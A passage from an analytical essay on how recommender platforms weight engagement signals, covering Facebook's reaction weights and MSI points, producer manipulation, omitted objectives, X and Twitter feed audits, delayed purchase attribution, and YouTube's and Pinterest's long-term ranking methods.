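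This bears on X's explanation for its report weight. The relative difference in reports can't exceed 200%, its value when one item gets all of them. If valued posts got 20% more likes than others, reports could then have at most about ten times the weight of likes, not 468 times. A neural network's errors needn't follow the counting formula, so the exact limit may not apply to X. Milli and colleagues also treat every wrong order as equally bad, but a platform may reasonably consider an abusive post much worse than a dull one, which is a better argument for a large penalty than the rarity of reports.

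### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested their formula on about 70 million links shared publicly on Facebook between 2017 and 2022. For each link, the data include the number of likes and of five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sorry and anger), broken down by users' age, gender and political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, which made some of them negative, so the team had to correct for the noise when estimating how likely people were to react.

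The dataset doesn't record what users valued, so Milli and colleagues assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit of value and that every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They used the same correlations to measure value-faithfulness. To estimate the error variances, they took 1,000 links and repeated the predictions on 100 random resamples of them.

They then ranked the links from each month of 2017 using weights calculated from the previous month's data, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. They compared three sets of weights. One followed the formula, one used value-faithfulness alone, and the third followed Facebook's reported practice at the time, which gave each emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Scaled to sum to one, Facebook's weights were 1/26 for a like and 5/26 for each emoji reaction.

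The formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow", while value-faithfulness alone put the most on "love" and "like". Links ranked by the formula had more total user value than links ranked by either alternative. User value was a sum of reactions weighted by faithfulness, so without prediction errors the faithfulness weights would have produced the most user value by definition. Likes probably got less weight for the same reason as clicks in the shop, where the more common response had the larger absolute error.

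The formula's top links also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated more highly. These results are more persuasive than the gain in user value, because neither measure uses reactions or is part of the formula. But nobody saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how users would have responded to them. It also used the same ranking for everyone, and it estimated reaction rates from the month it was ranking rather than from earlier data. It is still an assumption that "love" is a good guide to what people value on reflection.

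### Trying out a range of weights

At most platforms, employees choose the weights rather than calculate them from a formula. Milli and colleagues note that employees usually rely on live tests, user surveys and their own judgement, and that testing every combination typically takes too many resources. Knowing the spreads can reduce the resources this search needs.

Suppose the shop with the large catalogue tries 26 evenly spaced convex weightings, with purchase weights of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 1. Purchases have as much influence as clicks when the weight ratio is 15, or a purchase weight of 0.9375, so clicks would dominate in 24 of the 26 settings. A better search would multiply the ratio by a constant factor at each step. With ratios of 3.75, 7.5, 15, 30 and 60, purchases would decide the order of 16%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 84% of the conflicting pairs, so five settings would cover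 most of the useful range.

When the weights apply to training losses, as in the study by Wilm and colleagues at the retailer OTTO, the losses for different channels may not have comparable units. Their click loss measures how well the model picks the clicked product out of a sample of products, and their order loss measures how well it makes a yes-or-no prediction. The table shows how much the two losses differed on three public shopping datasets. Its last two columns give the reference values the team used for each loss, based on the worst values along the Pareto front.

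| Dataset | Clicks in training data | Orders in training data | Reference click loss | Reference order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diginetica | 906,000 | 12,000 | 3.86 | 1.12 |
| Yoochoose | 31.6 million | 1.12 million | 4.03 | 0.17 |
| OTTO | 194.7 million | 5.1 million | 3.91 | 1.02 |

On Diginetica and OTTO, the reference click loss is three to four times the reference order loss. On Yoochoose it is 24 times as large, although Yoochoose has the most orders per click. The size of a loss doesn't determine its gradient, so these ratios don't give the exact influence of each channel. But because they differ so much, an order weight of 0.5 may not give the same balance on all three datasets.

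Wilm and colleagues partly dealt with this through the extra term in their training loss, which penalises the model when one weighted loss is larger than the other. The weighted losses are equal when the unweighted losses are in inverse proportion to their weights, so weights of 0.8 for orders and 0.2 for clicks push the model towards an order loss a quarter the size of the click loss. Each setting of the weights then corresponds, at least approximately, to a particular point on the trade-off.

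The training weights were drawn unevenly, so that in about 41% of draws one of the two losses had more than 90% of the weight. The model therefore trained often near the ends of the range, where one loss has almost no influence.

The results were scored by the area between each Pareto front and its reference point, which grows as the front improves or covers more trade-offs. Raising the strength of the extra term from 0.02 to 1 increased this area by 1.4% on OTTO's data and 3.1% on Yoochoose. On Diginetica, where the model had only 12,000 orders to learn from, the same change reduced the area by 6.4%.

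## What happens when platforms change the weights

The calculations so far treated the items and the users' response rates as fixed. On a real platform, publishers write posts to suit the ranking, so new weights also change the posts available to rank. Facebook's weight changes between 2017 and 2020 are the best documented, because former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents about them in 2021.

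### Facebook's point system

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking formula gave each one five times the weight of a like, as the Washington Post's Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. People were posting and talking to each other less, and staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and so indicated a stronger response. Facebook also tended to put high weights on new features to encourage people to use them. The weight on live video could reach 600, until the company capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Weights chosen to promote a feature act as incentives and needn't reflect how much a response reveals about what users want.

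In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour interaction between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the point system staff used to measure these "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being and predicted they would spend less time on the site. Internal memos also attributed the change to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017.

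In tests run in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

The evidence about political content is mostly testimony. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. All of them had an interest in their own reach, and BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen by 13%. Their accounts are good evidence of what publishers thought the ranking rewarded, but they don't measure how much political content changed overall.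 Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed the clashes over Catalan independence, so it can't be attributed to the ranking.

One term in Facebook's formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other topics, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo. That condition is hard to meet because MSI was a weighted count of interactions, so cutting a term that generated many comments and reshares would normally lower it, whether or not users were better off.

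### The angry reaction

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed lower weights for some emoji that year, but Facebook declined to treat emotions differently. It acted in 2020, after further research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts.

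| Period | Like | Love and sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After Facebook made its last cut to the angry weight, from 1.5 to 0, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. They may be right, but they don't report how large the reductions were or how the data scientists measured them. Facebook also raised the weights on "love" and "sad" at the same time, and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The result also doesn't show how the earlier, larger cut from 4 to 1.5 affected activity.

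Some critics thought the Post had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline implied a higher weight for anger than for happier reactions, when all five emoji had the same weight. Reason (2021) pointed out that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, and quoted a commentator who concluded that "love" was about 25 times as important to the ranking as "angry".

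That conclusion doesn't follow, because a channel's total doesn't measure its influence. There were 63 billion likes a week, and one angry reaction for every 147 likes. A typical post with 1,000 likes would have about 7 angry reactions, worth 34 points at the original weight. If an inflammatory post with 1,000 likes had 400 angry reactions, they would be worth 2,000 points, twice as much as its likes. As with reports on X, the angry reaction could have little effect on most posts and still decide where a few ranked. This would also explain why removing it could reduce misinformation without visibly affecting total activity.

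Facebook's other safeguards also depended on the size of the scores. Facebook could cut a post's score in half if its system classified the post as harmful. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores would still leave them at the top of the feed.

### Producers who compete for rank

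Milli and colleagues extended their two-item model from the previous section by giving each item a producer who wants it ranked first. Each producer can put effort into increasing a user response without improving the item, for example by writing a misleading headline to get clicks.

Effort e_k on channel k adds w_k e_k to the item's score and costs the producer A_k e_k²/2. The number A_k is high for responses that are hard to manipulate. Let f be the gain in a producer's chance of ranking first per extra point of score. One more unit of effort then raises that chance by f w_k and costs A_k e_k. The producer stops when the two are equal, which gives

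e_k = f w_k / A_k

At a given f, doubling a channel's weight doubles the effort producers put into manipulating it, and doubling the cost of manipulation halves that effort. Both producers face the same f, because an extra point changes the gap between them by the same amount whoever gains it. They therefore make the same effort, which cancels out. The user sees the better item as often as if nobody had manipulated anything, so the weights that are best for the user don't change. Neither producer gains anything from the effort, but either would lose ground by stopping alone.

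In the previous section's example, one channel is more value-faithful and the other has the smaller prediction error. Suppose the less faithful channel also costs a quarter as much to manipulate (A = 1/4, compared with A = 1 for the more faithful one), and ranking first is worth 1 to a producer.

| Weights (more faithful, less faithful) | Chance that the better item ranks first | Effort on more faithful channel | Effort on less faithful channel | Cost to each producer |
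|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 76.0% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 80.4% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 82.9% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 84.1% | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.031 |

In this table, the weights that serve the user best are the worst for producers, who would prefer about 94% of the weight to be on the channel that is harder to manipulate. Producers waste the most on manipulation when prediction error is somewhere between very high and very low. If predictions are very noisy, the ranking is mostly luck, and if they are very accurate, the better item wins anyway, so manipulation isn't worth it in either case.

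The model leaves out the harm that Peretti and the Polish party described. In the model, manipulation changes an item's score but not the user's experience of it, whereas a party that attacks its opponents to get comments changes what people read. Even if every party does this and none rises in the ranking, the feed is nastier. Effort can also improve items, and Milli and colleagues note that their result for users wouldn't hold if it did.

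The efforts also cancel only because both producers have the same costs. If the producer of the worse item could manipulate both channels at half the other's cost, the chance that the better item ranks first would fall from 84.1% to 74.5% with the weights in the last row. The formula also stops describing an equilibrium if manipulation costs both producers less than about a fifth as much as in the example. Under the formula, the producer of the worse item would then spend more than its 16% chance of winning is worth, so it would do better to give up.

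Platforms will struggle to measure how publishers respond to new weights with ordinary live tests. If 1% of users get new weights, publishers have little reason to write differently, and whatever they write reaches users under both sets of weights. Facebook's tests in August 2018 could show how two groups of users reacted to the available posts, but not how publishers would have behaved if Facebook had kept the old weights. Milli and colleagues suggest watching indicators such as the quality of the top-ranked sites, because a ranking that favours poor sites probably encourages people to produce more sites like them.

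### What the objective leaves out

Facebook's points counted interactions, but not whether a post was true or people were glad to have read it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a system optimises only some of the things its designers care about.

One of their examples is a recommender with four goals, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Each goal gets a score, and total value is the sum of the four scores. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the squared scores at 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality more easily than the other two, so they tell the system to maximise only those.

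Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, which uses up the whole limit of 100. If the system raises the two measured goals together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
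| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first, because revenue and engagement quality had been neglected. After the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain, although the measured total keeps rising. Changing the weights on revenue and engagement quality doesn't help, because any positive weights eventually leave nothing for diversity and well-being, and a true total of at most 14.1.

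The proof of the general result assumes that raising any goal uses resources and lowering it frees some. If an omitted goal were above its minimum in an optimal state, the system could lower that goal slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. That would improve on the optimal state, which is impossible, so every omitted goal must end at its minimum.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. In the example, the loss is limited because squares cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true total falls below any given level if moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and if at least one omitted goal can fall far enough. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, since an extra unit of resources spent on a goal is worth less when people already have more of it.

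A real feed meets these assumptions only in part. Attention is limited, and much of what users value goes unmeasured. But a recommender can only show posts that exist, so the feed can't get worse without limit in the short run. Platforms also stop long before full optimisation, and they change their objectives. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about direction than as a prediction of how much worse a feed will get. An objective that improved a feed last year can damage it this year, even if neither the objective nor people's values have changed.

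Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold the omitted goals constant while it improves the others, so that every measured gain is real. This is hard to do for goals that nobody has listed or measured. Or the designers could update the objective regularly, so that it always contains the goals that would benefit most from extra resources. In the example, they should target revenue and engagement quality until all four goals reach 5, and then stop. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the steps between updates are small and the system never wastes resources. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the designers combine the remedies, by repeatedly targeting the goals with the highest and lowest returns and holding the others fixed, they eventually reach the best possible state.

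Facebook's repeated cuts to the weight on angry reactions look like updates of this kind, but they were slow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that designers can see the true state at each update and act on it. Facebook's data scientists had strong evidence in 2019, but the weight didn't reach zero until September 2020.

### Engagement ranking compared with other rankings

Outside researchers can't change a platform's weights, but they can compare its feed with another ordering of posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, made with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the team fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated both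 sets in random order without being told which was which.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
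| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Yet participants barely preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less than the newest ones. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two feeds could also draw on different accounts and only one used predictions. A ranking with the same predictions but a lower weight on replies might have looked quite different.

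The team also re-sorted each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the participant wanted to see more like them. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it dropped tweets from political opponents. Attacks on participants' opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. The test is weak evidence of how such a ranking would work on a full supply of tweets, because it had so few to choose from and half of them were picked for engagement.

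*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes another experiment, in which some participants got recommendations based on what they actually wanted to read and others got recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and enjoyed it more. But they felt that the second kind was a better use of their time, and said they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The platform's revenue depends on whether people actually do so.

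Evidence for lasting effects on attitudes is weaker. Milli, Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's rankings on hostility between political camps over two weeks to three months. The Twitter audit measured how people felt right after reading a tweet, so the two findings are compatible. Neither study measured what happens when publishers adapt, which was the main complaint about Facebook's 2018 change.

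### Replies on X

The most recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at where a misaligned ranking might come from. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, who filled out a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and dominance. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. Because they compared only posts from followed accounts, both feeds drew on the same supply of posts, which removes one weakness of the Twitter audit.

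The results are rank correlations, where 1 means that two lists of the 19 values are in the same order and −1 means that they are in reverse order. Participants' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking favoured. The correlation with the favoured values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

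Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Posts that participants liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, probably because people often reply in order to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the ranking could have learned to show people posts they would argue with.

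The explanation is plausible, but the study is observational and can't separate the effect of the reply weight from that of the rest of the system. The weight came from code that was more than a year old by the time of the study, and a weight alone doesn't reveal a channel's influence. The study also had few replies to analyze. Its 149 participants provided 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's news article about the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts in the paper show the opposite pattern.

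X had already changed how it treats replies. When 404 Media covered the study in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. Bier said that in July 2026 X multiplied the reply term by 15 for posts by a viewer's friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Because only relative scores matter, raising friends' posts pushes strangers' posts down the feed even if their scores stay the same. Facebook's multipliers for friends had the same purpose in 2018, and according to an internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. Bier gave no definition of ragebait and no data, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect. X could settle the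 question by varying only that multiplier between random groups of users and publishing the results.

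## How the right weights change with the horizon

So far the shop has counted only the clicks and purchases from a single session. If the item it shows also affects whether visitors come back, the same weights can favour item A when the shop counts one session and item B when it counts a whole year.

### From one session to many

Suppose visitors return with probability 0.8 after each session with item A and 0.9 after each session with item B, and the shop shows each visitor the same item every time. If the return probability is q, the expected number of sessions is 1 + q + q² + ... = 1/(1 − q). A visitor who sees A therefore has 5 sessions on average, and a visitor who sees B has 10.

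Over an unlimited horizon, A yields 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 clicks and 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 purchases per visitor, while B yields 0.4 clicks and 0.06 purchases. A now leads by only 0.1 clicks and B by 0.05 purchases, so the break-even ratio falls from 15 to 0.1/0.05 = 2.

| Sessions counted | Break-even ratio | Score of A at ratio 10 | Score of B at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 0.216 | 0.190 |
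| 4 | 10.7 | 0.354 | 0.344 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 0.403 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.536 | 0.651 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.600 | 1.000 |

A shop with a weight ratio of 10 should show A if it counts up to four sessions and B if it counts five or more. The shop values a purchase the same in both cases, but B's lead in purchases grows more than twelvefold between one session and an unlimited number, while A's lead in clicks less than doubles. When channels accumulate at different speeds, the same weights produce a different trade-off at each horizon.

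A longer horizon doesn't always favour purchases. If instead A's visitors returned with probability 0.9 and B's with 0.8, A would lead by 0.8 clicks in the long run and B by only 0.01 purchases, so the break-even ratio would rise to 80.

The shop can also keep counting single sessions and treat returning as a third channel, but the right weight on returning depends on the horizon too. At a ratio of 10, showing B instead of A loses 0.02 points in the current session and raises the chance of a return by 0.1, so B is the better choice if a return is worth more than 0.2 points. Over an unlimited horizon, a return is worth another 0.6 points if the shop would otherwise go on showing A, so B is better. If the visitor can come back only once, the return is worth at most 0.12 points, so A is better.

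Many systems give later feedback gradually less weight instead of ignoring everything after a cutoff. They multiply the value of feedback by a *discount factor*, γ, for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9 per session for both channels, the shop's break-even ratio is 6, about the same as if it counted ten sessions in full.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, provide some evidence from Taobao's product search. They trained a model to weight 17 predictions to raise a customer's total spending, and varied the period over which they counted that spending. The table shows the average weights on four of the predictions. Each purchase prediction is the estimated chance that a click leads to an order above a given value.

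| Spending counted over | Click | Order above 30 | Order above 100 | Order above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.331 | 0.144 | 0.127 | 0.158 |
| 2 days | 0.379 | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.189 |
| 3 days | 0.417 | 0.081 | 0.122 | 0.202 |
| 4 days | 0.404 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.205 |

With a longer horizon, weight moved towards clicks and very large orders and away from medium-sized orders. Zhang and colleagues think clicks matter more over several days because customers who explore more products end up buying more. That seems reasonable, but four days is a short horizon, and some of the variation is probably noise. The weight on orders above 10, for instance, fell from 0.108 to zero and then rose to 0.155.

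The horizon also matters for goals other than sales. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) discuss the trade-off between engagement and fair exposure for creators. Balancing exposure in every list may reduce engagement a lot now, but over a longer period a balanced platform may keep creators from leaving and keep users satisfied.

### Purchases that arrive late

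Even a shop that cares only about the current session has to decide how long to wait for its results. An *attribution window* is the period after a click or showing during which the platform credits a purchase to it. If the purchase comes later, the click or showing goes into the training data as a failure.

Suppose the shop uses a one-day window, and 60% of eventual buyers buy within it. The log then contains 1.2 purchases per thousand showings of A instead of 2, and 3.6 for B instead of 6. B's recorded lead shrinks from 4 purchases to 2.4, and the break-even ratio rises from 15 to 25. A shop with a ratio of 20 will show A, although B is better once all purchases are counted. The short window has the same effect as cutting the purchase weight from 20 to 12, but nobody chose that cut and it isn't recorded in any configuration file.

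Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, express the problem as an identity:

short-window purchase rate = long-window purchase rate × share of eventual buyers seen so far

If every item makes 60% of its sales on the first day, the shop can divide its purchase weight by 0.6. But people decide more quickly about some products than others. Suppose A is an impulse buy that makes 95% of its sales on the first day, and B is a sofa that makes 30%. The log then contains 1.9 purchases for A and 1.8 for B. A appears to lead on both channels, so no positive weights would select B.

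The standard correction goes back to Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, a study of advertising in which conversions could come up to a month after the ad. It adds a second model that predicts the delay. Let p be the chance that a click eventually leads to a purchase, and F(t) the share of eventual buyers who buy within time t. The chance of seeing no purchase by time t is then 1 − pF(t), and the chance that somebody who hasn't bought yet will still do so is

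p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

If every buyer clicks first, 15 of every 100 people who click on B eventually buy it. With the original 60% share, 9 buy on the first day. Of the other 91, 6 (6.6%) buy later. The model therefore treats a click without a purchase as weak evidence against a sale after a day and strong evidence after a month. Training on one-day labels alone would put the purchase rate at 9%, while a model that accounts for the 60% share can recover the 15%.

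The share of buyers who buy quickly is hard to learn. Li and colleagues point out that short-window labels can't distinguish an item that few people buy from one that people buy slowly. Late purchases contain information about delays, but they can mislead when traffic changes. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and half buy a week later, and the number of clicks has doubled since last week. Today's purchases then include twice as many from today's clicks as from last week's, so 67% of buyers appear to buy on the same day instead of 50%.

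TWICE, which Li and colleagues built for advertising on Kuaishou's Kwai app, trains its purchase model and delay model on separate streams of data. The purchase model trains on each click once, by default after an hour, using the outcome observed by then. When a purchase arrives, it updates only the delay model. To correct for changing traffic, the system compares the purchase with the number of buyers it had predicted from each earlier period.

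Li and colleagues tested this on 15.6 million clicks from Criteo's public data, with a 30-day window. They measured how much of the performance gap between one-hour labels and complete 30-day labels each method closed. By log loss, TWICE closed 90% of the gap and Chapelle's method 24%. On Kuaishou's own data, with 174 million clicks and a much lower purchase rate, the figures were 90% and 5%.

The damage looked smaller on AUC, which measures ranking quality. On Criteo, AUC was 0.835 with one-hour labels and 0.843 with complete labels. AUC is a poor guide to the harm in a weighted sum, because if a short window shrank all the purchase predictions by the same factor, their order would stay the same and so would their AUC.

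In an eight-day live test on 10% of Kwai's traffic, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The old system's predicted conversions totaled 96.1% of the actual number, and TWICE's totaled 99.0%. In a weighted sum with clicks, the old shortfall would act like a purchase weight about 4% too low. The old system already corrected for delay in another way, so the test measures the gain from a better correction, not the full harm of ignoring late purchases.

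Waiting longer is the simplest alternative. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) estimates that a 12-hour window on Criteo's data captures about 45% of the information in the final labels, while a 30-day window captures nearly all of it. The dataset is fixed, however, so the estimate leaves out the drawbacks of training on month-old behaviour. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends delay modelling to predicting how much customers will spend, where the same problem arises.

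A short window can also make purchases look too valuable, because refunds come even later than purchases. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) multiplies the chance of a purchase by the chance that the customer keeps the product, and gives each its own delay and window. If customers returned a third of their B purchases and none of their A purchases, B's lead would fall from 4 sales per thousand showings to 2, and the break-even ratio would rise to 30.

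### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

Correcting for delay recovers the eventual result of one recommendation, but it doesn't count the later visits that the recommendation leads to. In the return example, those visits reduced the break-even ratio to 2.

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that learns from several days of user histories how much discounted satisfaction follows each choice. It uses a small neural network, with roughly ten thousand parameters, which takes the existing predictions of clicks, watch time and other behaviour as input. The system replaced a hand-designed formula whose parameters YouTube had tuned by automated search.

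The system assumes that viewers look down a list and, at each video, click, leave the page or move on to the next one. Let c be the chance of a click and a the chance of leaving. The system ranks videos by

c / (c + a) × lift

The first factor excludes viewers who move on, because they can still click on something further down. *Lift* is the expected future satisfaction after a click minus the expected future satisfaction if the viewer leaves the page. Wu and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible under their assumptions, including that the future depends only on which video the viewer clicks.

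Subtracting the value of leaving can change the ranking. Suppose a viewer who leaves will still get 4 units of satisfaction from YouTube later, for example through the home page. One video has a first factor of 0.20 and leads to 5 units if clicked. Another has a first factor of 0.15 and leads to 5.5. Their scores without the subtraction are 1.0 and 0.825, so the first video ranks higher. Subtracting 4 from the units each video leads to changes the scores to 0.20 and 0.225, which puts the second video ahead.

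When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero in a live test, overall satisfaction fell by 0.46%, but the satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%. The system had improved the part of YouTube included in its objective at the expense of the rest, so a test confined to the watch page would have favoured the worse version.

The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the old formula, and the model of how viewers go down the list added 0.66%. The tests lasted weeks and the training histories cover only a few days, so both the objective and the results may miss effects that take months to appear. YouTube uses the system on its watch page, home page and short videos, although De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommenders as largely experimental.

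YouTube also has secondary objectives, and at first it combined them with satisfaction using fixed weights. Every time engineers added a feature or changed the model, the balance shifted and they had to search for new weights. The *constraint step* now recalculates the weights automatically:

1. The model learns a separate lift for each objective.
2. The system occasionally puts a random video at the top of the list and records the response.
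3. On these random videos, it measures how strongly the combined score correlates with the immediate response on each secondary objective.
4. It chooses the weights that add as little as possible to the main objective's score while keeping each correlation above a set minimum.

With one secondary objective, the answer comes from a quadratic equation. With several, the system applies the constraints one after another.

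The constraint step would double an objective's weight if a retrained model's predictions for that objective varied half as much as before, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. In one comparison, the same change to the model's architecture shifted a secondary objective by 13.15% with fixed weights and by 1.46% with the constraint step.

The method keeps a chosen balance stable but doesn't determine whether that balance is right, and staff still set the constraints with live experiments. The correlations use immediate responses, so YouTube pursues satisfaction over a longer horizon than it uses for its secondary objectives.

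### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where users collect images called pins, used a simpler method. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that is visible within a day and predicts whether people will keep coming back, then trained the ranking models to predict that behaviour.

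The search covered users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. A model predicted which users these would be from their behaviour on that day, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

Users who clicked a lot by their own standards were more likely to become regulars, but users who clicked a lot relative to the number of pins they saw were less likely to. Saving pins and exploring related pins in depth predicted becoming a regular on both measures. High click counts may therefore partly reflect long, shallow browsing, and a positive weight on clicks could suit an objective for today's activity but not one for next month's.

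Wang and colleagues turned these findings into three kinds of reward:

- **Deeper sessions.** A pin earns credit for saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session, discounted by the number of steps in between.
- **Quick exits.** A pin loses credit if the user opens it, closes it almost at once and does nothing further of interest.
- **New interests.** Training examples count double if the user engages with a pin unlike anything in their established interests.

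Extra heads can predict the first two, and their predictions are added to the usual weighted sum, with a negative weight for quick exits. An automated search sets the weights outside the ranking model. In practice, staff choose weights that improve measures related to retention without changing immediate engagement.

The penalty for quick exits shows why test length matters. Pinterest first counted any exit in under one second as quick. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed falling engagement and retention among less regular users. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of Pinterest. For less regular users, the chance of a useful follow-up action rose sharply at about half a second, so the one-second limit had penalised some pins that interested them. Pinterest reduced the limit to half a second for this group and searched for new weights.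 In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

Wang and colleagues report that rewarding deeper sessions raised successful sessions by 0.36% when the rewards counted downloads and screenshots. They also report about 0.1% more weekly active users. The increase in weekly users is better evidence of a long-term benefit, because a successful session is one that includes an action such as a save or download, and the system rewarded some of those actions directly. The evidence that deeper sessions bring people back sooner is weaker. People did return sooner after long sessions, by a median of two to three hours, but people who like Pinterest will naturally stay longer and return sooner.

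### Experiments that run for months

Keeping a short test running is the most reliable way to find out whether its early results are misleading. The best-known examples are tests of *ad load*, the number of advertisements a service shows. Choosing an ad load is much like choosing weights, because the platform trades immediate revenue against users' attention and future visits.

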